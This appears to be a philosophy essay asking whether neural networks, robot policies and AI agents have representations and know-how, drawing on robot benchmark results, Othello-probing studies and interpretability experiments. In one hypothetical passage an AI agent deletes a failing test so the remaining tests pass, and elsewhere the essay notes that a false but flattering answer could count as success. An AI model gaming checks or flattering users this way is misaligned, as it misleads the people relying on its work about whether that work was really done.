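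The snout example is a good warning against relying on resemblance, but it has less force against Harding's tests, which examine what a state does as well as what it looks like. However, Harding claims only that *components* of a network represent properties, not that the whole system believes or understands anything. The conclusion that a model understands grammar also depends on the view that understanding consists in having such states and using them well.

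### Whether the criteria answer the hard problem of content

The information criterion requires only covariation, which both sides agree is not content. The use criterion excludes unused correlations, such as a pattern that a probe can detect but the rest of the network doesn't use. But it doesn't exclude Watt's governor, which uses information about the engine's speed to control the valve. The answer to radical enactivists therefore depends on the misrepresentation criterion.

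Millière and Buckner explain that the tests by themselves can show that a state with a certain value caused the wrong verb form, but not that the state was *supposed* to indicate the subject's grammatical number. That requires a theory of the state's function, which is usually explained by a history of selection. For a network, that history is its training. The criteria therefore apply teleosemantics to networks rather than replace it.

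*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network that implements an algorithm almost perfectly, except that it treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong label. The paper calls it natural to say that the network misrepresents these inputs. But one could also describe the network as perfectly implementing a slightly different algorithm, which groups the two inputs together. Under that description, it makes no mistake. The first algorithm is the standard only because it gives the right answers for the task. Harding likewise defines a task as a set of inputs and a measure of how good the outputs are.

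Training is easier to examine than evolution because engineers know what they rewarded. Suppose that every cow in a network's training pictures stood on grass. An inner state might then have the function of detecting cows or of detecting grass, just as a frog's might be for detecting flies or for detecting small dark things. Engineers can add pictures of cows on beaches and retrain the network. This would reduce the indeterminacy by favouring cows over grass, but wouldn't remove it, because the state might still have the function of detecting anything that looks like a cow.

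Buckner has proposed a forward-looking alternative, on which a state's content is whatever the agent's own error correction tends to make it a better indicator of. This suits animals and robots that keep learning, and such error correction resembles the sensitivity to failure that separates skilled agents from ordinary thermostats. The theory is harder to apply to a model whose weights no longer change.

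If a network passes the tests, its inner states do more than correlate with things. This doesn't answer Hutto and Myin, who had already rejected this combination of covariation, use and function, and networks give them no new reason to accept it. But someone who agrees with Thomson that a songbird's template can be inaccurate would need a good reason to deny that a network's inner states can be inaccurate if the network passes the same tests.

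### What animals and infants require of the theory

Enactivism is at its strongest with creatures that act skilfully but can't speak. An infant reaches for a toy and a frog catches flies without making any claims, so an argument that starts from correct answers can't start with them. Cappelen and Dever mention other evidence in passing. They note that people judge that a dog expects to be fed, and they ask why, if a dog knows where its bowl is, models shouldn't know things too. But the dog shows what it knows by going to the bowl when it is hungry. For ChatGPT, they suggest a simple model in which it believes something because it is disposed to say it. An infant can't have beliefs for that reason, so it isn't obvious what the two kinds of belief have in common. Cappelen and Dever decline to offer a general theory of belief that would settle this.

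The appeal to inner representations has the advantage of not making the mind depend on speech, since philosophers developed much of it for animals. Millière and Buckner describe a minimal account of reasoning, in which an animal can reason without language or logical rules by comparing a new situation with familiar ones, using something like a mental map. Defenders of the appeal still have to show that a particular skill needs such a map, since the robot Herbert collected drink cans without one.

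Representationalists have to explain why children learn so differently from language models, which see many times more words than any child hears. Researchers have begun to train small models on amounts of language closer to what a child hears, to find out what a learner could pick up from them. Enactivists can explain the child's advantage by saying that children already know how to handle cups when they learn the word "cup". A representationalist can agree and say that handling cups gives children detailed representations of them. The two sides then largely agree on how children develop but disagree about what the handling contributes.

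The representational view has the most trouble with motivation, since even a perfect map of a house gives nobody a reason to go to the kitchen. Defenders of the view can reply that understanding differs from wanting, because a person can know the layout of a town without caring about it. That is plausible for adults, but infants and simple animals seem to tell things apart largely because some provide food or comfort and others are dangerous. Enactivists can explain why discrimination and need belong together in such creatures, whereas someone who defines understanding by structure alone has to add the need separately. But the enactivist account has the awkward consequence of attributing sense-making to a bacterium that tracks little more than rising and falling chemical concentrations, while denying it to a language model that can explain the bacterium's chemistry.

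## Whether trained machines have know-how and norms of their own

Rolla and Huffermann define know-how by what an agent does: whether it acts, succeeds stably and is sensitive to how well it is acting, by norms whose history it shares with others. Their definition mentions neither metabolism, which autonomy-based enactivists care about, nor inner maps, which their representationalist rivals care about. A machine could in principle meet all of its conditions. Four cases show how far existing machines meet them: a thermostat, a robot policy that puts groceries in a basket, a language model that gives one answer about how to pick up a cup, and an AI agent that spends a night repairing a program.

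### Acting and succeeding

By acting, Rolla and Huffermann mean more than changing one's surroundings in response to them, which a thermostat does when it switches on the heating. They say that stable success takes "ongoing effort by agents". The robot and the AI agent come closer to this, because what they do next depends on how their last step turned out. The language model has nothing to grip a cup with, so it lacks know-how with cups, like the person who can recite the rules for a task but can't act on them. It may still know how to do something else, such as answer questions.

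But it is hard to say when an answer has succeeded. The robot succeeds if the soup ends up in the basket, and the AI agent succeeds if the program works. An answer might count as a success because it is true, because the user liked it, or because it was a likely continuation of the question. A false but flattering answer could meet the last two criteria.

### What robot tests show about stability

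The best evidence on stability comes from tests of robot policies. Researchers often use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Each task comes with 50 recorded demonstrations for training. Most of the policies tested are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. By 2025, the better ones succeeded more than 90% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects shifted too slightly for a viewer to notice.

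A success rate above 90% rules out luck but not memorization, which Rolla and Huffermann's contrast between a gymnast and a lucky novice doesn't cover. A robot that has memorized one sequence of movements will succeed every time as long as nothing around it moves.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, therefore varied the tasks in seven ways, including camera position, the arm's starting position and object layout, to produce 10,030 variants. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports much better results from a rerun of π0, one of the policies they tested, so the original figures for π0 should be read with caution. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, report the highest scores so far. The table gives success rates in per cent, and its "all variants" column also covers changes in wording, lighting, background and image noise.

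| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Objects rearranged | All variants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 74.2 | 69.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 68.9 | 53.6 | Fei and colleagues |
| π0, rerun | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 76.4 | 69.4 | *ΔWAM* |
| CogACT2 | 99.4 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 90.2 | 94.6 | Liang and colleagues |

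*RoboSeed* (2026) warns that some kinds of change are harder than others, so the differences between columns should be read with caution. It tested a policy whose score fell from 96.75% to 80.03% on the same variants.

The 2025 policies had clearly memorized a good deal. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the arm grasped the soup. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed its movements. Fei and colleagues found that several policies performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target had moved. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one.

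Memorization isn't the whole explanation, however. A robot that merely replayed recorded movements wouldn't need cameras, but when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero. With only the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. So the policies were using the camera images, though black images are also unlike anything in their training and may have disrupted them for that reason alone.

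Broader training helps with some changes more than others. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting position. CogACT2 then did well on both after training on only the ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, though its earlier training included about 9,800 hours of other robot recordings. The 2025 finding that policies fail when the camera or the arm moves therefore no longer holds for the best policies.

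Larger changes to the task still cause frequent failures. On Zhou and colleagues' test, CogACT2 succeeded 98.9% of the time when the instruction was reworded and 87.7% when the objects looked different, but only 32.7% when the objects had been moved and 33.5% when the robot had to do something else with them. The other policies Liang and colleagues list did worse on both of the last two changes.

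The implications for know-how depend on how we describe the skill. CogACT2 is very stable at moving a bowl from roughly its usual place to a plate, but not at putting a bowl on a plate if that includes bowls in unusual places. Rolla and Huffermann don't say what fixes the relevant range of conditions, but when we say that someone can put a bowl on a plate, we normally expect them to manage it wherever the bowl is within reach. It therefore seems fair to credit the policy with a narrower skill than the task's name suggests. Rolla and Huffermann allow for degrees of skill, since they accept that one can be more or less successful at something and that mastery consists in improving.

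Liang and colleagues also built a test in which the scene stays the same and only the instruction changes. CogACT2 always chose correctly between pressing a stapler and lifting it. When told in which order to stack three coloured blocks, it succeeded 10.8% of the time, although it stacks three blocks in over 90% of ordinary trials. There are six possible orders, so a robot that stacked perfectly but ignored the instruction would have succeeded about 17% of the time. The policy seems to know how to stack blocks but not how to follow an instruction about their order.

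Some failures are weak evidence about know-how. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 93,800 trials of seven policies with 22 kinds of disturbance, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. But some of these disturbances, such as blocking part of the camera's view or delaying the robot's commands, would hamper a person too. Adding competing content to the instruction is a more informative test because it leaves all the information the policies need in place. Even in its mildest form, it reduced the success of two policies almost to zero, while the other five kept 60% to 73% of their normal success.

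*Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) moved robot policies to five other arms without retraining them. A successor of π0 failed every trial, while a policy whose designers had built in the geometry of the arms succeeded in 80.2% of trials on average. Rolla and Huffermann hold that the right way to act depends on the agent's body, so failing with a different arm doesn't show that a policy lacked know-how with its original arm.

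### Sensitivity to failure and a shared history

A robot policy keeps adjusting its movements to what its cameras show, so it is sensitive to its surroundings. It is much less sensitive to whether its way of acting works. The arm that closed on empty air had images showing that nothing was there. A hundred such failures would not have changed its next attempt, because the weights of these policies stay fixed during use. A language model that gives one answer has even less opportunity to correct itself, since it stops before its answer has any effect.

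AI agents do better because they receive the results of their steps. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues let a language model direct a robot policy. The model has the policy carry out a step, receives the result and selects the next step, for up to 100 rounds. On Zhou and colleagues' tasks with swapped objects or changed goals, the robot policy alone succeeded 50.0% of the time. Putting an untrained language model in charge lowered this to 18.1%, so feedback is of little use to a system that can't interpret it. After training, the combination reached 71.0%. The language model had been trained on the same tasks from other starting positions, but the combination also reached 72.2% on Fei and colleagues' variants, which were not used in training.

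Machines easily meet the condition of a shared history. According to Rolla and Huffermann, the norms of an ability depend on the many other individuals who helped to shape it. Robot policies learn from recordings of people at work, and language models learn from what people have written. Even a thermostat has a design that generations of engineers improved. If the condition requires a *biological* inheritance, it excludes machines by definition.

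The following table is this text's inference from Rolla and Huffermann's definition, which they do not apply to machines themselves.

| Condition | Thermostat | Robot policy | Language model giving one answer | AI agent on a long task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Only in a thin sense | Yes | Only by producing text | Yes, on a computer |
| Success | Room at the set temperature | Object in the right place | Unclear: true, helpful or likely | Program works |
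| Stability | Yes, within limits | Partial, weak when objects move | One answer can't show it | Often, where results can be checked |
| Sensitivity to the norm | No, unless it learns from its errors | Slight | Very little | Yes, during the task |
| Shared history | Engineering design | Human demonstrations | Human texts and ratings | Human texts and ratings, and results of earlier attempts |

The AI agent meets the conditions best, so by this definition it has the strongest claim to know-how. But the table can't show whether the norms the agent is sensitive to are its own.

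### Training compared with selection, teaching and design

Training resembles natural selection in that it favours whatever happens to work. For each task, Liu and colleagues had the language model make several attempts and gave attempt *i* a reward *R*ᵢ of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They then compared each reward with the average for the other attempts:

A*ᵢ* = R*ᵢ* − (average reward of the other attempts at the same task)

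If two of six attempts succeed, each success scores 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and each failure scores 0 − 2/5 = −0.4. Training then makes the responses in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all six succeed or all six fail, nothing changes. Training, like evolution, favors whatever does better than the alternatives.

Radical enactivists ground a frog's directedness at flies in a history of this general kind. They can't easily object that a machine's standards came from outside, since frogs didn't choose their own standards either. But the robot raises the same difficulty for them as the frog. During training the salad dressing always stood in about the same place, so training couldn't favour reaching for the bottle over reaching for that place. When the bottle is gone and the gripper closes on air, whether the robot has failed depends on whether its target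 was the bottle or the place.

However, training differs from natural selection in an important way: failure does not directly affect the machine. A frog that can't catch flies starves, and this is how its failure affects its descendants. A failed attempt in training does nothing to the machine until software turns it into a number and uses that number to adjust the weights. People decide what goes into the number. Liu and colleagues, for instance, discard attempts that fail because of a fault in the surrounding software. Natural selection has no equivalent step, so a frog that starves has no more offspring, whether the cause was a drought or poor aim.

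In this respect training is more like breeding. Farmers have long bred sheepdogs to standards that suit farmers, and nobody concludes that herding isn't the dog's own skill. But a sheepdog also needs food and rest, whether or not a farmer wants it to. The example therefore shows only that an animal with norms of its own can acquire others from outside, and leaves open whether a system that got all its norms from outside could have any of its own.

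The comparison with a child has the same problem. Rolla and Huffermann mention that babies start to smile at adults when they are about a month old. Adults smile back and give them more attention, which babies need to survive. The attention works as a reward because the baby already needs it, whereas a training signal doesn't have to satisfy any need the machine already had.

Some training looks more like upbringing. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and is then trained to produce the revised answers directly. This is a bit like a child who first applies a parent's rule deliberately and later follows it without thinking. But the child may eventually drop the rule because it conflicts with other things the child cares about. A model's principles could also conflict,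 but they would all have come from its training.

The last comparison is with tools such as knives. A knife is sharp or blunt by the standards of the person cutting, and it does nothing to meet those standards. Trained machines differ because their designers don't specify how the machines should succeed, and may not know what the machines have learned. For example, no one programmed the policy to reach for the place where the bottle usually is. So the designer's intention doesn't settle what standard the machine has acquired.

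Even the training objective can differ from the standard that people later apply. CogACT2 learns to reproduce movements, and its training error measures how far its predictions are from the correct movements, not whether the soup ends up in the basket. Some of its training examples come from ordinary photographs. Software draws a robot arm into the photograph and computes how the arm would reach an object such as a mug. Liang and colleagues stress that these examples are not evidence of successful physical action, as no robot ever touched the mug. The success condition for such a policy comes from the people who recorded the demonstrations for a purpose and from the test that later checks the result. By contrast, the reinforcement stage for Liu and colleagues' language model rewarded it only for completing the task.

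### Error correction and what is at stake

One might reply that only what a system does now should matter, not where its standards came from. People get their standards from evolution, parents and employers. If someone notices that their work falls short and corrects it, it would be strange to deny that the standard is theirs because a teacher introduced it. Some AI agents also notice and correct their mistakes, so by the same reasoning the standards they use are theirs too. Andrade Junior and Silva make a similar point when they complain that enactivists judge machines by their origin rather than their conduct.

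This argument shows that a norm can come from outside a system and still be the system's own. It is less convincing as an account of what makes a norm the system's own, because a thermostat that learns how long a house takes to warm up also corrects its errors. Someone could accept that this thermostat has norms of its own in a small way, but most people would probably rather say that it has become better at following ours.

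Suppose the agent repairing a program overnight can't get one of the tests to pass, so it deletes the test, and all the remaining tests pass. The agent has succeeded if its standard is that no test fails, but it has cheated if its standard is a working program. If the standard is the agent's own, something about the agent should determine which standard applies. Its later behaviour, such as whether it restores the test when it finds that the program still crashes, would be good evidence of which standard governs what it does. But a little more training could give it the other standard, and nothing about the agent would count against the change.

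Enactivists say that this is because nothing is at stake for the agent. A bacterium that swims towards an indigestible molecule loses energy however anyone describes its goal, and training it to prefer such molecules would kill it. In their theory, having something at stake therefore both determines what counts as failure and makes failure bad for the system. The agent's ability to correct errors does neither by itself, though it does mean that a standard guides what the agent does.

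Keshet instead requires that an agent be able to see that it has broken a commitment and either own up to this or reject the commitment, as a person who makes a promise can. On Keshet's view, models that write out their reasoning don't do this when they choose between possible answers, because they select by likelihood, consistency or some outside score and don't recognize reasons as reasons. This may be a sensible requirement for moral responsibility, which is Keshet's subject. It is too strong for know-how, since a frog knows how to catch flies but can't reject a commitment.

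Rolla and Huffermann's definition requires only that the agent be sensitive to the right way of acting. An AI agent that tests and repairs its work plausibly meets that requirement, and can then have know-how under norms that people set for it. If "agent" in the definition means a system with purposes of its own, as it does in *Linguistic Bodies*, the AI agent does not qualify, whatever its skills. Rolla and Huffermann therefore have to either accept that some machines have know-how or exclude them using a theory of life that the definition leaves out.

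### Truth conditions without a basic level

In Rolla and Huffermann's hierarchy, each level consists of the one below plus something else, and truth conditions come last. An infant can reach for a cup before it can draw one or say anything about it. A language model seems to reverse this order. It produces true or false sentences about cups but has never handled one well or badly. If the hierarchy is right, this shouldn't be possible.

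The hierarchy can accommodate a language model if the basic level doesn't have to be in the model itself. "Hold the cup by its handle" has truth or correctness conditions because English speakers handle cups and talk about them. Barandiaran and Almendros similarly say that ChatGPT can group words around mothers, mice or forests only through the traces people have left in texts. On this reading, the model's sentences have propositional content even though the model itself has none. But the hierarchy then describes a community's practices and no longer specifies what an individual speaker must be able to do.

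The order may also just be the one in which humans happen to develop. Rolla and Huffermann couldn't easily accept this, since they say that basic content is *logically* prior to accuracy and truth.

One could also look for a basic level outside the handling of objects such as cups. Barandiaran and Almendros compare an AI agent's tools to a body and an environment, although they deny that such systems are autonomous agents. If a conversation or a computer can be an environment, then a language model might have practical skills there. A reasonable test is whether the model's acts change the supposed environment, whether those changes feed back to the model, and whether the acts can turn out badly regardless of what the model says about them.

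A single answer fails this test because the model receives no response to it, but a longer conversation does better. Rolla and Huffermann describe someone on a date who says something that turns out to be hurtful, notices that something is wrong and apologizes. A model can also respond to signs that it has offended a user and try to repair the conversation, and it can fail, since an apology may make matters worse. So it does seem that a model can be good or bad at conversation. But success depends largely on how the user reacts, and a user may be delighted with a false answer, so skill in conversation doesn't supply the missing basis for statements about cups.

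A computer passes the test more clearly. If an agent writes a program with a mistake in it, the program crashes, whatever the agent has said about it. The agent can then change the program and run it again. So although an agent's statements about cups still rest on people's handling of cups, it has something like the basic level for statements about programs and files, because it both says that a function returns a list and works with what the function returns.

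Liu and colleagues' system extends this to physical objects, at least in simulation. The language model produces words about a bowl, an arm moves a bowl, and during the reinforcement stage the result affects which words the model later produces. This does somewhat more than connect a speaking machine to a grasping one. But the effect was fairly small. Most of the improvement, from 18.1% to 65.1%, came from imitating another model's successful attempts, and learning from its own results added the last 5.9 percentage points.

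### Guessing and sensitivity to truth

A system can produce sentences that have truth conditions even if it doesn't respond to whether they are true. Keshet argues that language models do this, because their training objective captures regularities in language use and not truth. But that describes only the first stage of training. When later stages reward answers that pass an automatic check, as in mathematics and programming, the objective includes something close to truth.

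How a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer could give limited evidence. A tester might ask it factual questions, set aside those it answers correctly, and count how often it guesses on the rest instead of admitting it doesn't know.

A low rate of guessing wouldn't prove that a model is sensitive to truth, because a model that refused every question would score 0%. A model sensitive to truth would decline the questions it would get wrong and answer those it would get right. The rate can't show whether a model does both, because it covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

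A high rate wouldn't prove the opposite either. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs *c* points and declining earns nothing. A model whose chance of being right is *p* gains on average by answering whenever

p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > c/(1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile, as in exams that don't deduct marks for errors. With a one-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that often guesses might be unable to detect when it doesn't know the answer, or it might have learned to guess because its training didn't penalize wrong answers.

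Varying the penalty would help distinguish these explanations. If a model told about a higher penalty began to decline mainly the questions it would have got wrong, it would be sensitive to its chances of saying something true, and so to the norm in the sense that Rolla and Huffermann's definition requires, although somebody else would still have set the penalty for false answers.

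## What experiments show about representation and skill in artificial systems

Two robots might collect cans equally well, one with a map of the room and one without, so success rates don't show how a machine succeeds. To find out, researchers have to analyse the machine's workings or interfere with them. They have done both with systems ranging from wheeled robots to language models.

### Skill without a map

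Herbert, the can-collecting robot from Brooks's laboratory, is the usual example of skill without a map. In *Intelligence without Reason* (1991), Brooks describes how its parts worked together with almost no communication. One subsystem found a can and drove the robot up to it but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started the reach when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore put a can into Herbert's hand, and the arm would pull back as it did after a successful search.

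Herbert didn't have to store the information that a can was in front of it, because when its wheels were stopped, a can was usually within reach. We can explain its behavior by describing what each sensor detects and what it triggers. Saying that the reading "wheels stopped" represents a can, and misrepresents one when the robot is merely stuck, adds nothing to that explanation.

The same laboratory also built a robot that used a map, Maja Matarić's Toto. It followed walls, stored the landmarks it passed as a network of nodes, and used the network to find its way back to them. Toto had to head for places beyond the range of its sensors, while Herbert only had to respond to what its sensors could detect. The two robots support Brooks and Chemero's view that the need for representation varies from case to case.

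Engineers wrote Herbert's rules. Randall Beer instead let an evolutionary algorithm find a solution, which he then analysed in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003). His simulated agent moves left and right along a line while objects fall towards it, and it has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven distance sensors and 14 artificial neurons. The state *y* of each neuron changes according to an equation of this form:

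τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here *I* is the input from the sensors, *w* is the strength of a connection from another neuron, θ is a fixed bias, and σ maps the other neuron's output into the range from 0 to 1. The constant τ determines how slowly the neuron responds. Because of this lag, the network's response to a reading depends on earlier readings.

The agent moves underneath the object, sweeps back and forth, and then either stays there or moves away, without identifying the object before it acts. The sweeping turns a difference in shape into a difference in how the sensor readings change over time. In some trials Beer swapped the circle for a diamond in mid-fall. The agent responded to the new shape if the swap came early and to the old shape if it came late, with no sharp moment of decision in between.

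Beer explains this by treating the network, the body and the object as one system. For any fixed position of the object, the equations give the state the network would settle into. But the object is falling and the agent is moving, so that state keeps shifting and the network keeps following it. The agent's final move results from this whole history, and Beer explains it without referring to an inner symbol for "circle".

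In *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (2012), Marco Mirolli tested whether the traces of earlier readings in such networks stand in for anything. He evolved agents for simple categorization tasks and examined their inner states. In the first task he found no representations, but agents without inner states also did well, so the task hardly required such states. After he modified the task to make it more "representation-hungry", the agents' inner states did qualify as representations.

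Beer himself came to a conciliatory view. In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015), he and Paul Williams analysed an agent that sees two circles fall one after the other and has to judge the second's size relative to the first. The first circle has gone by the time the agent must act, so something has to preserve information about its size. Beer and Williams traced the flow of this information through the system, and separately described the system's dynamics as before. They present these as two related explanations of the same behaviour.

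These agents show that a dynamical explanation doesn't rule out a representational one. They do refute the claim that recognizing a shape *requires* an inner description of it, which helps every kind of enactivist. But they aren't an example of sense-making as autonomy-based enactivists understand it, because Beer chose which shape the agent should catch and missing a circle did the agent no harm.

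### The Othello network

The best-known evidence for representation in a trained network comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any line of opposing discs that it traps. A move is legal only if it flips at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs already on the board, but a record of a game lists only the squares played.

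Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on records of Othello games for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The network received only sequences drawn from 60 possible moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. In the main version, the games consisted of random legal moves, so the network learned which moves are allowed, not which ones win. After training, it produced an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization can't explain this, because there are far too many possible games. Another network was trained on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and it still made almost no errors in games that started that way.

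Li and colleagues then used probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Because these probes were small neural networks, they might have been powerful enough to compute the board from the list of moves. To test this, the researchers applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network. The probes got 26.2% of the squares wrong with the untrained network but only 1.7% with the trained one, so training had made the board much easier to decode.

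To find out whether the network used this information, they altered its activity until the probe gave a different colour for one square. They then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The two lists differed by 0.12 moves on average, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect. The method worked just as well when no legal game could reach the altered board.

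Simpler probes, which only look for a direction in the network's activity, had mostly failed. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, examined the same network and found that these probes worked when they looked for "disc of the player to move" and "disc of the opponent" instead of black and white. This makes sense, since which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. A probe can therefore miss information if the researcher chooses the wrong categories. An enactivist might add that the network's categories reflect what it has to do next rather than how an onlooker would describe the board.

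The network meets the information and use criteria about as clearly as any known system, and it fits Rolla and Huffermann's levels surprisingly well. Training rewarded only success at predicting moves, and the network developed a structure that matches the board because it helped with prediction. This is a small example of accuracy developing from success, with no social practice of map-making inside the network, though people invented the game and chose what counted as success.

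### Good predictions from rules of thumb

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) treats results like these as support for the idea that language models can learn the rules of a complex system instead of memorizing patterns. But researchers can decode a board from a network even if the network doesn't compute it in a unified way. Millière and Buckner report that later research found a "bag of heuristics" in the Othello network, meaning many local rules, some of them in conflict, whose combined output is usually right.

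Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a test that doesn't look inside the network at all. It examines what the network learns most easily when it has little to go on. One of their examples is a counter that moves along a row of five squares. A network learns to predict legal moves from sequences of "left", "stay" and "right". Vafa and colleagues then give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network further on 100 labelled sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and check two things:

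- whether sequences that end on the same square get the same label
- whether sequences that end on different squares tend to get different labels

On both measures, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is no better than guessing. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, always predicted legal moves along the row but scored only 0.48 and 0.68. All three moves are legal on each of the three middle squares, and the network tended to treat these squares alike.

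The Othello results depend on the question asked. The table compares a transformer that had already learned to predict moves with one trained on the new tasks from scratch.

| Test | Started from scratch | Had learned Othello moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same random label | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Different boards, different random labels | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |
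| Whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half | 85.5% correct | 96.5% correct |
| Whether black has more discs on the edge squares | 96.7% correct | 99.6% correct |

Vafa and colleagues emphasize the first two rows, where learning the game didn't help. They also found that the network was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. This is possible because the network receives the full list of moves at every step, so it can work out the legal moves afresh each time and doesn't need an exact record of the board.

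The last three rows support a more favourable conclusion. The network had learned something about the discs that it could use to answer questions it wasn't trained on, which would be hard to explain if it had learned only lists of legal moves. The random labels are also an odd test of understanding, since a good human player might not notice that two different openings led to the same board either. Together, the results suggest that the network has usable information about the board but doesn't organize what it learns around the board as a whole.

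Vafa and colleagues' other main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means the predictions capture all the variation in the data). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's mechanics, since force follows from the masses and the distance, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different one to these predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force depend only on a cosine of a cosine of one mass. When the predictions came instead from a simple method that used the true masses and positions, the search recovered Newton's law all five times.

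*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether networks of this kind can get from prediction to physics depends heavily on the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together. It never learned this well, and its inner states encoded the points on a circular orbit as four blurred clouds. Because it represented distances so poorly, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on them.

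Liu and colleagues gave the network coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training to make it more stable, and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian, after Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton, who explained them.

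The name "Newtonian" may claim too much, because Liu and colleagues used probes but no interventions. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position *r* is roughly

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (Δt)² a(t)

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Anyone who has the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one can therefore recover the acceleration, and with it the direction and strength of the force, by simple addition and subtraction. A probe might do exactly that, even if the network never used the force to make its prediction. To settle the matter, researchers could alter the supposed force state and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

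Liu and colleagues regard the Keplerian network as a curve-fitter that lacks true understanding, but it made the more accurate long-range predictions. It also seems to represent something real, since the planets move in ellipses. It presumably lacks a way to deal with cases where the ellipse no longer helps, such as a planet that a passing star has disturbed. On the representational view, this is a difference in how much a system understands, which fits the case better than an all-or-nothing verdict.

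Enactivists should be careful about using these findings against machines, because Herbert, which they have praised for thirty years, can also fairly be described as a collection of local rules with no central model. If relying on such rules shows that the Othello network understands nothing, it shows the same about Herbert. The relevant difference is that Herbert's rules depended on constant contact with the cans and the room, which corrected its course as it moved. The Othello network receives only a list of moves, so its rules have to work without feedback from a board.

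### What researchers can read in language models and robot policies

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three 2025 language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so they resembled Ryle's chess player, who can recite the maxims but doesn't see which one applies. The test covered only five solar systems and models that developers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence about current models.

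More recent experiments intervene on the inner states of full-sized models. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method for finding, for each word in Claude's vocabulary, the pattern of activity that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later. When Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears, although neither the question nor the answer contains the word. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency to the correct ones for China. A stored association between a question and its answer wouldn't produce this result. Several different processes seem to use the same state.

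The patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. When the researchers deleted the most active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. In another experiment, they gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

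The Spanish experiment gives Ryle some support. Claude's ability to write Spanish didn't depend on the state it used to say which language it was, much as a fluent speaker needn't first consider the proposition that the conversation is in Spanish. An intellectualist could answer that Claude has the same knowledge in another form elsewhere, and the researchers think that its knowledge of the language is at work in both tasks. So the experiment separates a skill from one particular representation, but doesn't show that the skill involves no representation. The result also doesn't fit radical enactivism's main distinction, between wordless skill and language, because it separates practised from reflective uses of language.

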